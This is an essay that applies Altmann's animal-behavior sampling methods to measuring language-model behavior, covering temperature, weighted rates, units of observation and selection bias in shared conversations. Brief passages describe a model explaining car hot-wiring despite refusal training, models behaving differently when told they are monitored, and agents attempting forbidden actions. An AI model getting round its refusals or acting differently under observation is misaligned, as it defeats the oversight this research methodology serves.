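# Ad libitum, focal and scan sampling of animal behavior as guides to sampling language-model outputs

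## Why observers of animals need a sampling rule

A troop of monkeys does more in a minute than anyone can write down, so biologists who study animals by watching them need a sampling rule. The rule settles in advance which animals the observer will watch, when, and which of their acts to record. It also determines which questions the observer can later answer from the notes. People who study language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots and automated agents, face a similar limit. A widely used model produces far more text than anyone can read, so researchers judge its behavior from a small part that somebody chose to look at.

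Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from primatology, particularly Jeanne Altmann's *Observational study of behavior* (1974). Altmann reviewed every method of sampling behavior known to her and asked which questions each could answer. According to the BBVA Foundation's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Award goes to Susan Alberts, Jeanne Altmann* (2023), she graduated in mathematics in 1962 and travelled to Kenya the next year for a thirteen-month study of baboons at Amboseli, where she co-founded a long-running research project in 1971. She wrote the sampling paper before she began her doctorate, and Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that it has been cited more than 16,000 times. The same profile credits her with developing focal sampling, which means following one chosen animal at a time, but her contribution was to define and compare the methods. Her paper lists earlier users of focal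 sampling, from researchers studying children's behavior in the 1930s to observers of gulls in the 1960s.

### Field notes before 1974

Most field workers kept what Altmann called "typical field notes". They wrote down as much as they could, or whatever was easiest to see, and chose the animals, the behaviors and often the hours of watching as the day went on. She named this ad libitum sampling (Latin for "at one's pleasure"). Observers record whatever they notice and find worth noting, with no rule for choosing subjects, times or behaviors, so their notes favor conspicuous animals and acts. Researchers also described their procedures only in part when they published, and seldom justified them, so "you couldn't tell how most people did it," as Altmann told Princeton Alumni Weekly.

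In *Raising Darwin's Consciousness*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (1990) recalls that the first researchers to study wild monkeys tended to watch the adult males, who were fewer, larger, more boisterous and easier to tell apart than the females. She also attributes this focus to the researchers' belief in Darwin's theory of sexual selection, which gave males the active role. A rule about whom to watch would have made them record females too, but it would have done less to counter the theory, which also influenced which behaviors they thought worth defining.

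Altmann begins by noting that observers are sampling whenever they cannot continuously record everything that every member of a group does, which in practice is always. Even for a single baboon, she and her husband, the biologist Stuart Altmann, could not record every social act along with its timing and duration, the partners and the distances between them. She suspected that an investigator often picks a procedure "without being aware that he is making a choice". The Altmanns had done something similar themselves. Their data on baboon social behavior showed a midday peak, which may have arisen because they were more likely to take a break when little was happening.

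### The question comes before the method

Altmann's paper leaves aside how to choose a research topic, how to define categories of behavior and how large a sample should be. It assumes that the investigator arrives with an exact question, and her example shows how much that assumption demands. "Are males more aggressive than females?" is too loose to sample for. The investigator must first say which acts count as aggressive, and whether the question concerns all ages or only adults. Even then she finds at least five reasonable readings:

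1. Do males spend more of the day in aggressive behavior?
2. Do males start aggressive bouts more often?
3. Are the aggressive acts of males more serious or more dangerous?
4. Do aggressive acts make up a larger share of all that males do?
5. Is a male that receives an aggressive act likelier than a female to answer with another?

For the first reading, the observer has to time the aggression and know how long each animal was under observation. (Altmann's text at one point cites the third reading as the question about time, which looks like a slip for the first.) For the second, the observer has to count bout onsets and, again, record the time spent watching. For the third, the observer has to grade the severity of a fair sample of aggressive acts, including mild ones. For the fourth, the observer also has to record non-aggressive acts, because they belong in the denominator. For the fifth,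 the observer has to record each aggressive act together with what its recipient did next.

These readings can give different answers for the same animals. Suppose a male and a female are each observed for ten hours, and we count only the fights that each of them starts. The male starts six fights of ten seconds each and performs 60 acts in all. The female starts three fights of two minutes each and performs 20 acts in all. He starts fights twice as often, but her fights last six minutes in total while his last one minute, and fights make up 15% of her acts but only 10% of his. An observer who recorded only the onsets of fights would report that the male is more aggressive and could not tell that the female ranks higher on the other two measures.

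Altmann calls the set of events that an observer must sample to answer a question the question's sample space. Different readings of the same question usually have different sample spaces, and an observer needs biological judgment, rather than Altmann's methods, to decide which reading matters most.

### Events, states and rates

Much of the difference between the readings depends on whether the observer treats behavior as events or as states. An event is behavior taken at an instant, such as its onset, when a monkey sits down. A state is behavior that lasts, such as being seated. If the observer counts each sitting at its onset, a monkey that is already seated when the session begins and stays seated throughout adds nothing to the count, even though it could account for 100% of the time seated.

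Altmann also distinguishes frequency, the number of times a behavior occurs, from rate, which is that number divided by the observation time. Suppose an observer sees a dominant male copulate 12 times in 40 hours and a subordinate male 5 times in 10 hours. The dominant male has the higher frequency, but the subordinate has the higher rate, 0.5 an hour against 0.3. Altmann complains that many published comparisons of frequencies are really claims about rates, which nobody can check without the observation times. In everyday language, "I frequently sunbathe" can refer to either the number of outings or the share of the day spent sunbathing.

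Some comparisons, though, are about conditional probabilities rather than rates. "Males hit more often than females" compares rates, while "the aggressive acts of males more often involve hitting" compares the probability that a given aggressive act is a hit. An observer can estimate that probability without knowing how long they watched, provided that the aggressive acts in the notes are a fair selection.

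### Sampling rules as controls

Altmann was also answering the occasional claim that only laboratories could produce accurate studies of behavior. She distinguished internal validity, which concerns statements about the sample itself, from external validity, which concerns generalizing from the sample to other situations or populations. Housing all of a laboratory's monkeys under identical conditions raises internal validity, because differences in housing then cannot explain differences in their behavior. External validity depends partly on how closely the cages resemble the monkeys' natural habitat. She thought laboratory workers had neglected external validity and field workers had neglected internal validity, because both groups assumed that internal validity requires experimental manipulation.

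She rejected the assumption, arguing that experimental controls exist to eliminate rival explanations of the data and that manipulation is only one way to do that. The psychologist T. C. Schneirla had observed in 1950 that controls in the field are usually "observation-selective". A sampling rule is a control of this sort. Suppose an observer picks the next baboon from a table of random numbers and watches it for a fixed period. If the notes then show more fighting by males, the observer can set aside one rival explanation, that fights drew attention to the males in them. The observer does this without caging or provoking any baboons, so the social life under study stays as it was.

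The argument seems right, but a sampling rule controls only the observer's own choices. Random selection of subjects cannot show whether males fight more because they are male or because they are larger. Altmann also states that she assumes the investigator has already selected the locale and the population, and even a perfect rule applied to one troop at Amboseli would not show how baboons behave elsewhere.

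### Seven methods

Altmann found seven main methods in the literature and summarized the recommended uses of each. In her summary, "sequential constraints" are the ways one act makes the next more or less likely, and "synchrony" is the tendency of group members to do the same thing at the same time.

| Method | What the observer records | Events or states | Recommended uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad libitum | Whatever seems worth noting | Either | Ideas for later study; rare but significant events |
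| Sociometric matrix completion | Extra observations of pairs on which data are thin | Events | Asymmetry within pairs |
| Focal | All specified behavior of one chosen individual, with the time watched | Either | Sequential constraints; percent of time; rates; durations; nearest neighbors |
| All-occurrence | Every instance of a few behaviors in the whole group | Usually events | Synchrony; rates |
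| Sequence | An interaction from its beginning to its end | Either | Sequential constraints |
| One-zero | Whether a behavior occurred at least once in each interval | Usually states | None |
| Instantaneous and scan | What one individual, or each visible one in turn, is doing at preset moments | States | Percent of time; synchrony; subgroups |

Matrix completion is the most specialized method on the list. An observer who wants to know which monkey in each pair usually grooms the other may find that some pairs have hardly met, and so spends extra time watching those pairs or provokes a contest between them. The extra data can show that monkey A grooms monkey B more than B grooms A, if the observed encounters between them are a fair sample, the outcomes are independent and the odds stay constant. The data can't show whether A grooms more than B overall, because the observer has inflated the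 counts for some pairs and not others.

*Recording methods*, a later textbook chapter by Patrick Bateson, separates two decisions that Altmann's list combines. Sampling rules specify whom to watch and when. The options are ad libitum, focal, scan, and "behavior" sampling, which corresponds to Altmann's all-occurrence method. Recording rules specify how to write the behavior down, either continuously or at intervals by the instantaneous or one-zero method. Bateson warns against using "focal sampling" as another name for continuous recording.

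A case in Altmann's paper shows why the warning is useful. Montgomery Slatkin wanted to know how baboons divide their time and thought it crucial to stay with one animal all day, but he could not log every change of activity for that long. He therefore logged every change during selected half-hours and noted the baboon's activity once a minute for the rest of the day. In Bateson's terms, he changed the recording rule but kept the same sampling rule. Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez (2022), in *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods*, note that few people make this distinction outside the textbook, and they themselves call recording rules "sampling methods".

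### How a language model produces a response

Some researchers already study AI systems the way ethologists study animals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents, language models that can take actions, on an island where their instructions name no objective. The researchers replayed recorded runs, listed the recurring activities and used the list as an ethogram, a catalog of a species' behaviors, citing Altmann for the practice. They ran 13 agents for 30 hours each, all from identical initial conditions. Field workers cannot restart an animal from the same conditions, but researchers can do this with a language model, and the repeated runs are informative because chance normally affects what the model writes.

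A model takes in a context, which is everything available to it when it produces its next response: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, documents and the results of any tools. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the context it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. *Large Language Models* (2026) writes each step as

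$$f_m \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid f_{1:m-1}),$$

where $f_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $\pi_m$ is a distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. The prompt stays fixed throughout, and the finished response is one draw from the model's distribution over all possible responses to that prompt.

Small uncertainties about each token add up over a response. If the most likely token had a probability of 90% at every step, a 100-token response would contain only the most likely tokens with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Two responses to the same context will therefore rarely match word for word, though they may well make the same point.

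A setting called temperature controls how widely the probabilities spread. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token to 87% and reduces the last to 0.08%, while raising it to 2 reduces the first to 45% and raises the last to 8%. If the last token began an unusual kind of reply, an observer would see that kind about once in 1,300 draws at temperature 0.5 and once in 13 at temperature 2. A rate of unusual replies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

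Developers often also remove the least likely tokens before the draw because, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, the draw occasionally picks very improbable tokens, which can spoil the text. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the response repeatable, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that some variation persists.

*LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool that sends one prompt to one model between three and twenty times and measures how much the outputs differ. It can also run the prompt at six temperatures. One test prompt produced 456 words at temperature 0 and 382 at temperature 2, where the vocabulary was more varied. But the response at temperature 2 is only one sample, and another might be longer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends trying a prompt at several temperatures and reporting the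 sampling settings along with the model and the prompts.

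## What stands for the animal, the group and the moment in a language model

Altmann could take her units for granted because a baboon is the same animal in the morning and the afternoon, an observer can count the members of a troop, and a watch measures how long each animal has been in view. Anyone who applies her sampling designs to a language model must first decide what counts as an individual, what counts as a group and how to measure time. These decisions determine which claims the samples can support.

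### Candidates for the individual

The obvious candidate for the animal is the model itself, meaning its weights, the numbers set during training that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Most people who ask how a model behaves want a claim about the weights, but they observe one response at a time, each to a particular context. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a review of which entities associated with language models, if any, could be minds, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the individual partly because its behavior differs so much between contexts. Hardware is a worse candidate because a service may send successive turns of one conversation to servers in different states, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once. A record sorted by machine would therefore split up conversations and mix the pieces.

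A single conversation is a better match for an animal, because it has a beginning, a history and an end. An observer can therefore make claims about order, such as whether flattery grows as the conversation goes on. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favors treating the individual as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If the service switches models partway through a conversation, Chalmers still counts one individual, but Beckmann and Butlin count two. On their account, the individual persists because the model carries internal information forward from token to token, and a change of model breaks that link. In Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 channels from earlier text feeding the calculation at token 101. Jonathan Birch thinks the links between steps are too thin for anything to persist. An observer can leave this dispute open, but should log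 which model wrote each response to avoid attributing one model's flattery to another.

An agent run is a longer history of the same sort, in which the model also uses tools and may keep files. It supports claims about what a system does over a whole task, but the system includes more than the model's weights. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) compares the model to the brain, which enables action but does not determine it. An agent with an email account can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window. Files can also allow an individual to persist after the software clears its context, which happened every hour to the agents in the island study.

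The remaining candidate is a persona, a character that the model portrays. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes language models as actors or authors that can simulate characters. A persona can recur across thousands of conversations, so it would support claims such as "the default assistant character flatters in 6% of its responses". But it is hard to decide which responses belong to a persona. If an observer excludes a harsh reply as out of character, that choice raises the measured rate of flattery. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that both of Beckmann and Butlin's persona-based views require personas to be fairly discrete and stable inside the model, and that they consider the evidence for this preliminary.

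Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer, and an observer can work with a less complete answer than they need. The observer only has to follow individual runs, whether conversations or agent tasks, and treat the weights, system prompt and tools together as something like a species, since many short-lived individuals share them. One run is then enough to show that it became more flattering after its tenth turn, but showing that model A becomes more flattering after ten turns requires many runs.

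### Candidates for the group and the clock

Altmann assumed that the individuals in a group interact, but most concurrent runs of a model don't. Thousands of people may be talking to the same model at once without any conversation affecting another. A scan of those conversations can show how the model's activity is divided at a given hour. But if many of them turn to the same subject on the same evening, the cause is probably external, such as a news event or a new system prompt, whereas baboons that start feeding together may be responding to each other. Agents that share a simulated world are more like a troop, and *TerraLingua* (2026) records both cooperation and aggression among such agents.

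The group can also be a set of contexts for one model, which lets the observer make claims about how the model's behavior varies with circumstances. If the group is several models, the observer can compare them, but an average across them describes what users receive only if the observer weights each model by its usage.

An observer can measure time in a model's output by counting tokens, words or turns. Tokens come closest to the model's own steps, since it performs one pass of calculation for each. Counting them lets the observer treat flattery as a state and report how much of the text it fills. Words are safer for comparing models, because different models divide text into tokens differently. Turns match what a user experiences and suit counts of events, but they can range from a single word to ten pages.

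The number of hours a conversation takes depends on the speed of the hardware and how quickly the user replies. The model starts from the same text whether a conversation resumes after a minute or a week, so its next response has the same probabilities unless something in the context gives the date. Hours do matter for questions about exposure, such as how many flattering replies a service sends in a day or how long an agent acts before a person checks on it.

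### The overall rate of a behavior

Suppose the observer counts responses and wants to know how often a model shows some behavior across all the contexts that the claim covers. Let $w_c$ be the share of responses that the model gives in context $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that a response in that context shows the behavior. The overall rate is

$$R = \sum_c w_c\,p_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

If a response can contain the behavior several times and the observer counts every instance, $p_c$ becomes the average number of instances per response. Real contexts rarely repeat word for word, so in practice each $c$ is a class of similar contexts and $p_c$ is an average over the class.

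Here is an invented case with three contexts and two models:

| Context | Share of responses | Model A flatters | Model B flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 85% | 2% | 6% |
| Comments on the user's own writing | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Advice on a personal decision | 5% | 10% | 10% |

For model A the rate is $0.85 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.062$, or 6.2%. For model B it is $0.051 + 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.076$, or 7.6%. Users therefore receive more flattery from B. A researcher who wrote the same number of test prompts for each context would weight each context by one third and get 17.3% for A and 12% for B, which reverses the order. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different populations of contexts.

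In longer conversations, the shares depend partly on the model, because its earlier responses become part of the context and affect what the user asks next. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for an opinion, such as whether single-use plastics should be illegal, and for a related action, such as choosing between single-use and reusable utensils. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models had debated the subject or read about it. Two models that begin in the same contexts can therefore end up in different ones. A comparison that uses the same $w_c$ for both models is exact only for first responses, or where the researcher holds the earlier turns fixed.

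### Five readings of a question about flattery

"Does model A flatter users more than model B?" is as loose as Altmann's question about aggression. Let flattery mean praise that an informed reader would judge undeserved. The question still has at least five readings, which follow hers in order:

| Reading | Unit | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does flattery fill more of A's text? | A word in a flattering passage | All the words A writes |
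| 2. Does A start to flatter more often? | The onset of a flattering passage | All of A's responses |
| 3. Is A's flattery more serious? | A flattering passage, graded for the harm it could do | All of A's flattering passages |
| 4. Is more of what A does flattery? | A conversational move, such as an answer, a question, a correction or a compliment | All of A's moves |
| 5. When a user disputes a criticism, is A likelier to replace it with praise? | A's response to the dispute | All the disputed criticisms |

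A model that opens every reply by calling the question a great one scores high on the second reading and low on the first, because the compliment takes up only a few words. On the fourth reading, a terse model can rank above a talkative one that flatters just as often per response, because the terse model makes fewer moves of other kinds. The fifth reading requires at least two exchanges and a real or simulated user who objects, so a researcher who records only single replies to single prompts can't measure it, however many replies they collect.

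The weighted sum works for the second reading without changes. For the first reading, the shares must be measured in words, because long responses contribute more text. The third reading depends on where each model's flattery occurs. In the invented case, comments on writing produce 65% of A's flattering responses (0.040 out of 0.062), while factual questions produce 67% of B's (0.051 out of 0.076). If A's flattery then gets higher grades for harm, the only reason may be that undeserved praise for a manuscript does more damage than undeserved praise for a question. The researcher could check this by comparing the two models' grades within each context.

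### Where the comparison with animals fails

Researchers can restart a model from an identical context, which field workers cannot do with an animal, so they can draw a hundred more responses to it and estimate $p_c$ directly. Feuillade--Montixi (2023), in *Studying The Alien Mind*, also recommends changing one part of the context at a time. In the paper's example, a model explains how to hot-wire a car despite training to refuse. The researcher moves the scene to another location, makes the request less panicked or shortens the prompt, then samples again to see which detail mattered. These reruns require control of the model's state. A company that offers a model over the internet can alter the weights or add hidden text to the context without telling anyone, and a rerun with the same prompt then does not start from the same state.

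Record-keeping also differs, because software can log every word a model produces, even if nobody can read it all. The observer can therefore apply a sampling rule afterward, then apply a different one to the same log. *TerraLingua* uses an automated reader, the "AI Anthropologist", to tag events such as foraging or aggression in each agent's log and check the tags against the log. An automated reader removes the limit on how much can be read, but people still choose the tags, and its mistakes could favor conspicuous acts just as a human's would.

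Whether a log is complete also depends on what counts as behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that some studies consider only a model's final output while others include the intermediate steps. A log of final answers would miss a forbidden action that an agent tried and then abandoned. *Is this machine playing?* describes its view of its agents as more privileged than an ethologist's view of animals, because the agents reason in English. But Friedman and Duede caution that models' accounts of their own steps are often misleading. The observer should therefore record written reasoning as further behavior, but not rely on it to explain what the model did.

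The most basic difference is that a baboon goes on foraging after the observer leaves, whereas a model computes nothing until someone, in most tests the researcher, supplies a context. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports 100 debates between language-model agents under five conditions, with system prompts that described different social settings. The agents' language differed systematically between the conditions. One condition kept the description of monitoring but replaced the human researchers with an automated auditor, to separate the effect of being watched from that of who was watching. Because the prompts announced the monitoring, the experiment shows that models write differently when told about an observer, but not how they write when they would have to infer that one is present.

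### Whether a model's behavior can be spontaneous

Altmann wrote her guide for observers of "spontaneous social behavior", which she contrasted with research in which the scientist manipulates the subjects. Behavior can be spontaneous in this sense and still be a response to something, as when a baboon runs from a leopard. A model's outputs can therefore be spontaneous too, even though they always depend on input. When a user asks a model for help and a researcher reads the log a month later, the user is part of the model's surroundings, like the leopard, and the researcher had no part in the exchange.

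People also call behavior spontaneous when no instruction asked for it. The island agents bowled with a rock although nobody had mentioned bowling. But they had received the word "Begin", automatic prompts to continue and, in the main experiment, a file describing them as curious and easily bored. The researchers had therefore asked for activity in general, though not for bowling.

*What LLMs Think When You Don’t Tell Them What to Think About?* comes closer to giving no instruction, with 256,000 samples from 16 models under prompts that gave them almost no direction. DeepSeek's models often wrote religious text, while Qwen's frequently wrote multiple-choice questions. Prompts this empty can hardly explain the difference, so it probably reflects the models. But a near-empty prompt is also a context, and users rarely supply it, so in the weighted sum these samples estimate $p_c$ where $w_c$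 is close to zero.

It seems better to call such behavior "unrequested" and to keep "spontaneous" for behavior in contexts that the researcher did not create. Behavior can be spontaneous in Altmann's sense and still be requested, as when a user asks for a compliment and the model flatters them.

### Proposals for an ethology of language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* traces the comparison with ethology to scientists who proposed a field of "machine behavior" in 2019. *Large Language Model Ethology*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, took up the idea as a research agenda for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The series mostly encourages such research rather than offering a method for it. Its author says it does not try to lay rigorous foundations, and held back about 80% of it out of dissatisfaction.

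Feuillade--Montixi's fuller argument rests on the history of animal psychology. Experimenters in the tradition of Pavlov and Skinner controlled as many variables as they could and tested specific hypotheses, so they learned little about anything they had not thought to test. Field workers such as Jane Goodall, who lived among chimpanzees, saw far more, but their biases affected what they reported. Feuillade--Montixi wants researchers to combine the two approaches and thinks models make this unusually easy, because a researcher who notices something odd in a conversation can save the context and start experimenting on it within minutes.

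The post also argues that tests should suit the species. The primatologist Frans de Waal recalled that scientists once thought humans were uniquely good at recognizing faces, having tested other primates mostly on human faces. Those primates turned out to recognize faces of their own species very well. According to the post, researchers make a similar mistake when they ask a model whether it agrees with a statement and treat the answer as its opinion, because the question's wording affects which answer the model predicts.

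Researchers who look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside a model often use a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether, say, a sentence is true. Friedman and Duede object that a probe may not distinguish believing something from merely accepting it as a basis for action. Both states guide behavior, but philosophers expect a belief to survive a change in the practical stakes, while an acceptance may not. The researcher therefore has to observe the system in several contexts.

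They support the argument with two examples that Krakauer and colleagues used to criticize neuroscience. The first is that nobody would discover that birds fly by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. The second concerns weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals across the whole fish, but observations of the fish catching prey showed that such wide signals mainly serve communication and that prey produce narrow ones. When the researchers applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

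One could object that the comparison understates the value of internal access, since researchers can inspect every number in a model but can't do that with a fish. The fish example indeed supports only a moderate conclusion, because the researchers needed behavior to choose the right signal and physiology to find the filter. Friedman and Duede accept this and say that work on internal mechanisms deserves to continue.

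Their own proposal is to treat the conversation as the model's environment. A researcher can vary it by changing the weights or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available, or how much earlier text the model keeps. They warn that behavior in one context need not hold in another, which in the terms used here means that each $p_c$ needs its own evidence. But they don't discuss how common each context is, so someone who followed their advice would learn how a model's behavior varies but not the $w_c$ needed to calculate an overall rate.

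Observation may still be needed even though experiments on models are cheap. *Naturalism in the study of LLMs* quotes Larissa Schiavo, who thinks observation has become more important because of recent results on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, better-controlled tests alone will not show what it does elsewhere.

A more serious worry is that observers lose their detachment. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* infers that there is "somebody home" in language models, partly because several short stories by Claude and Qwen models shared a mood and each had a character whose skills were of no use to anyone. But the author had already given those models custom prompts and many hours of introspective exercises, which could have produced the mood, and concedes that the theme might just be common. A commenter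 fears that people who investigate models in Goodall's manner end up with warped judgment about how meaningful the outputs are. The commenter compares this with attempts to teach gorillas sign language, where the teachers did much of the leading, but admits to arguing from about one and a half cases.

People who study animals have faced this problem before. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) recounts that George Romanes studied animal minds in the nineteenth century by imagining what he would do in the animal's place. C. Lloyd Morgan responded with a rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain the behavior. Along with Morgan's limit on interpretation, observers can use a sampling rule to limit their choice of which behavior to report. The person who requested the stories could have requested some from fresh contexts without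 the exercises, then asked a reader who did not know which were which to look for the mood.

Feuillade--Montixi raises a difficulty for the whole comparison. A clever prompt can make a model portray almost any character, so there may be no single animal to study. This would be a strong objection to describing a model's temperament from a few conversations, but it is a weaker objection to the weighted sum, which requires only that the probability of a behavior within each context be stable enough to estimate. If the character changes with the context, the values of $p_c$ will differ widely, and the researcher will have to sample more contexts before claiming anything about the model as a whole.

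## Ad libitum sampling and the over-recording of conspicuous behavior

Users and researchers often support a claim about a language model with a conversation that somebody thought was worth saving. A collection of such conversations is an ad libitum sample, because no rule determined which ones to keep. Altmann's objections to ad libitum field notes apply once a reader starts counting the entries, and most of those objections also apply to saved conversations.

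### What a count of field notes assumes

Suppose an observer's notes on a troop of rhesus monkeys contain 60 entries for grooming and 30 for fighting, and the observer concludes that the monkeys groom more often than they fight. Altmann points out that this conclusion assumes fights were no more likely than grooming to attract the observer's attention, or that any such difference was negligible compared with the real difference in frequency. A comparison between classes of animal, such as "adult females groom more than adult males", assumes that grooming was equally likely to be recorded whichever sex performed it. "Males fight more than females groom" needs both assumptions.

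Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the true numbers of two behaviors, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the probabilities that the observer sees and writes down any one instance of each. The expected numbers of entries, $r_1$ and $r_2$, then satisfy

$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} = \frac{n_1}{n_2}\times\frac{q_1}{q_2}.$$

The notes give only the left-hand side. If the observer caught half of everything, the troop groomed 120 times and fought 60 times. If fights were noisy and the observer caught 60% of them but only 20% of the grooming, the troop groomed 300 times and fought 50 times. If those percentages were reversed, perhaps because the monkeys fought in thick foliage, the troop groomed 100 times and fought 150 times, and the observer's conclusion was wrong. Longer notes would not help, because adding entries doesn't change the ratio of $q_1$ to $q_2$.

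Altmann sees no way to justify either assumption for ad libitum notes, because the observer follows no rule to offset the tendency to notice conspicuous animals and acts. She allows that studies might still be comparable if the bias always had the same direction and size, but thinks it seldom does. So when two studies disagree, a reader cannot tell whether the observers could see different things, chose to record different things or watched populations that really differed.

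In 1991 the primatologist Irwin Bernstein compared ad libitum with focal scoring of agonistic behavior (aggression and the reactions to it) in rhesus monkeys. The ad libitum notes tended to miss brief responses and underestimated how much younger animals took part in social interactions. So the chance that an act was recorded depended on both the kind of act and the class of animal, as Altmann had warned. Missing brief responses also distorts conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an animal responds to a threat. If young monkeys usually respond with a quick grimace and adults with a long chase, the notes will make the young ones look passive.

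### Hours that nobody watched

The midday peak in the Altmanns' baboon data also shows that choosing observation hours ad libitum can bias a rate even when the observer logs those hours correctly. Suppose that baboons average 20 social acts an hour both in the morning and at midday, but that half of the midday hours are busy, with 30 acts, and half are quiet, with 10. Over 20 midday hours, the observers stay for all ten busy ones and take a break during five of the quiet ones. They record 350 acts in 15 hours, or about 23 an hour. If they skip every quiet hour, they record 30 an hour, 50% above the true rate.

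Dividing by the time watched does not help here, because the time watched depended on the behavior. Altmann contrasts this with a rule such as "start recording whenever the troop enters the forest". That sample also depends on what the animals do, but a reader knows how and can restrict the conclusions to behavior in the forest. When observers break off whenever they feel like it, nobody, including the observers, can later reconstruct how the sample depended on the behavior.

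### Correcting for visibility

Some primatologists thought the main bias in their notes came from visibility, because animals that spend more of the day in plain sight get more entries. The zoologist Neil Chalmers, who studied mangabeys in Uganda, counted the visible animals of each age and sex every half hour, then compared his notes on social behavior with what those counts would predict. Donald Sade picked two minutes at random from every hour he spent with the rhesus monkeys of Cayo Santiago, walked through the group and listed each animal he could find and identify. Glenn Hausfater used checks of this sort to correct his counts of the encounters he had seen each animal take part in.

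Let $p(O_i)$ be the probability that animal $i$ appears in one of these visibility checks. If it appeared in $n_i$ of $N$ checks, the estimate of $p(O_i)$ is $n_i/N$. The correction assumes that there is a positive number $K$, which Altmann calls an "observability constant", such that for every animal $K\,p(O_i)$ equals the probability that the observer records its participation in a behavior. If the notes contain $x_i$ participations by animal $i$, the estimate of the true number is

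$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{N}{K\,n_i}\,x_i.$$

Nobody knows $K$, but it cancels when the observer compares two animals. Hausfater therefore calculated relative numbers, multiplying each $x_i$ by $n_m/n_i$, where $n_m$ is the count for the animal that appeared least often in the checks. An animal that never appeared has no corrected value, because $n_i$ is zero.

Suppose a dominant male is seen in 80 of 100 checks and a subordinate in 40, and the notes list 24 encounters for the dominant and 12 for the subordinate. The correction gives $24 \times 40/80 = 12$ for the dominant and leaves the subordinate at 12. The dominant male apparently has more recorded encounters only because he was twice as easy to see.

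Altmann found no published test of the assumption behind this. The visibility checks might not measure visibility correctly, since an observer searching for every animal scans the group differently from one recording behavior. Her main objection is that even accurate visibility figures would not be enough unless the chance of recording a behavior were proportional to them, and she gives three reasons why it may not be.

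How easily an observer sees an animal can depend on what it is doing. A subordinate male monkey may mount females only where the other monkeys, and therefore the observer, cannot see him. Even if he is in view for as much of the day as a dominant male, the observer could miss more of his matings.

Some behavior also makes the participants visible. A long chase can bring both animals into the open, and then it no longer matters which of them is usually easier to find. If all the encounters in the example were chases of this kind, the observer saw every one of them, so the original figures of 24 and 12 were right and the correction wrongly made them equal.

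Finally, observers often see more than they can record, so what they record depends on their preferences. They may pay extra attention to an animal they rarely see and write down more of what it does when it appears. Its count is then too high for the time it was visible, and multiplying that count by a large factor to correct for the short time makes the error larger.

In any of these cases, the correction can make the figures worse. An observer could check this by comparing the corrected figures with results from an unbiased method, but Altmann notes that someone who has those results usually no longer needs the correction.

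### From a conversation to a post

People who share conversations with a model make the same kinds of choice as a field worker, and several more. They choose the prompt, and those hoping for a startling reply tend to write prompts that few other users would. Most chat services also let them discard a dull reply and draw another from the same context. If 2% of replies to a prompt are startling, a user who draws up to ten has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of getting at least one. A screenshot of that reply doesn't show how many others the user discarded first.

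Users also decide when to end a conversation. If they stop at a startling reply, nobody learns whether the model would have withdrawn it in the next turn. They may also crop the conversation, which can remove the instruction that asked for the behavior. They then decide whether to post it, and others decide whether to repost it. Seeing the same screenshot 20 times indicates how popular it is, but it is still only one case.

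Even the decision to post can reverse the apparent frequencies by itself. Take 10,000 invented conversations, of which 2,000 contain a dull behavior, such as a needless apology, and ten contain a startling one, such as a threat:

| Behavior | Conversations that contain it | Chance that the user posts it | Expected posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |
| Startling | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

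The posts contain five startling cases for every dull one, although the dull behavior is 200 times as common in the conversations. The posts overstate the relative frequency of the startling behavior by a factor of 1,000 because people are 1,000 times as likely to post a startling case as a dull one. The number of startling posts also depends on how many people use the model. If usage doubles and the model stays the same, readers will see about ten startling posts instead of five and may think the model has got worse.

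A correction for visibility would fail here too because, as with the chases, the behavior itself made the conversation visible. The six posts come from 2,010 conversations, so on average users posted one in 335. Multiplying each count by 335 gives 1,675 startling conversations and 335 dull ones. The total is correct, but the estimate for the startling behavior is more than 160 times too high.

Altmann's other two reasons also have equivalents. People who freely post their coding sessions may not post the advice they get about their marriages, so how readily a user posts in general is a poor guide to whether they will post a particular kind of exchange. People also scrutinize a new model more than an old one, so its oddities are more likely to become public.

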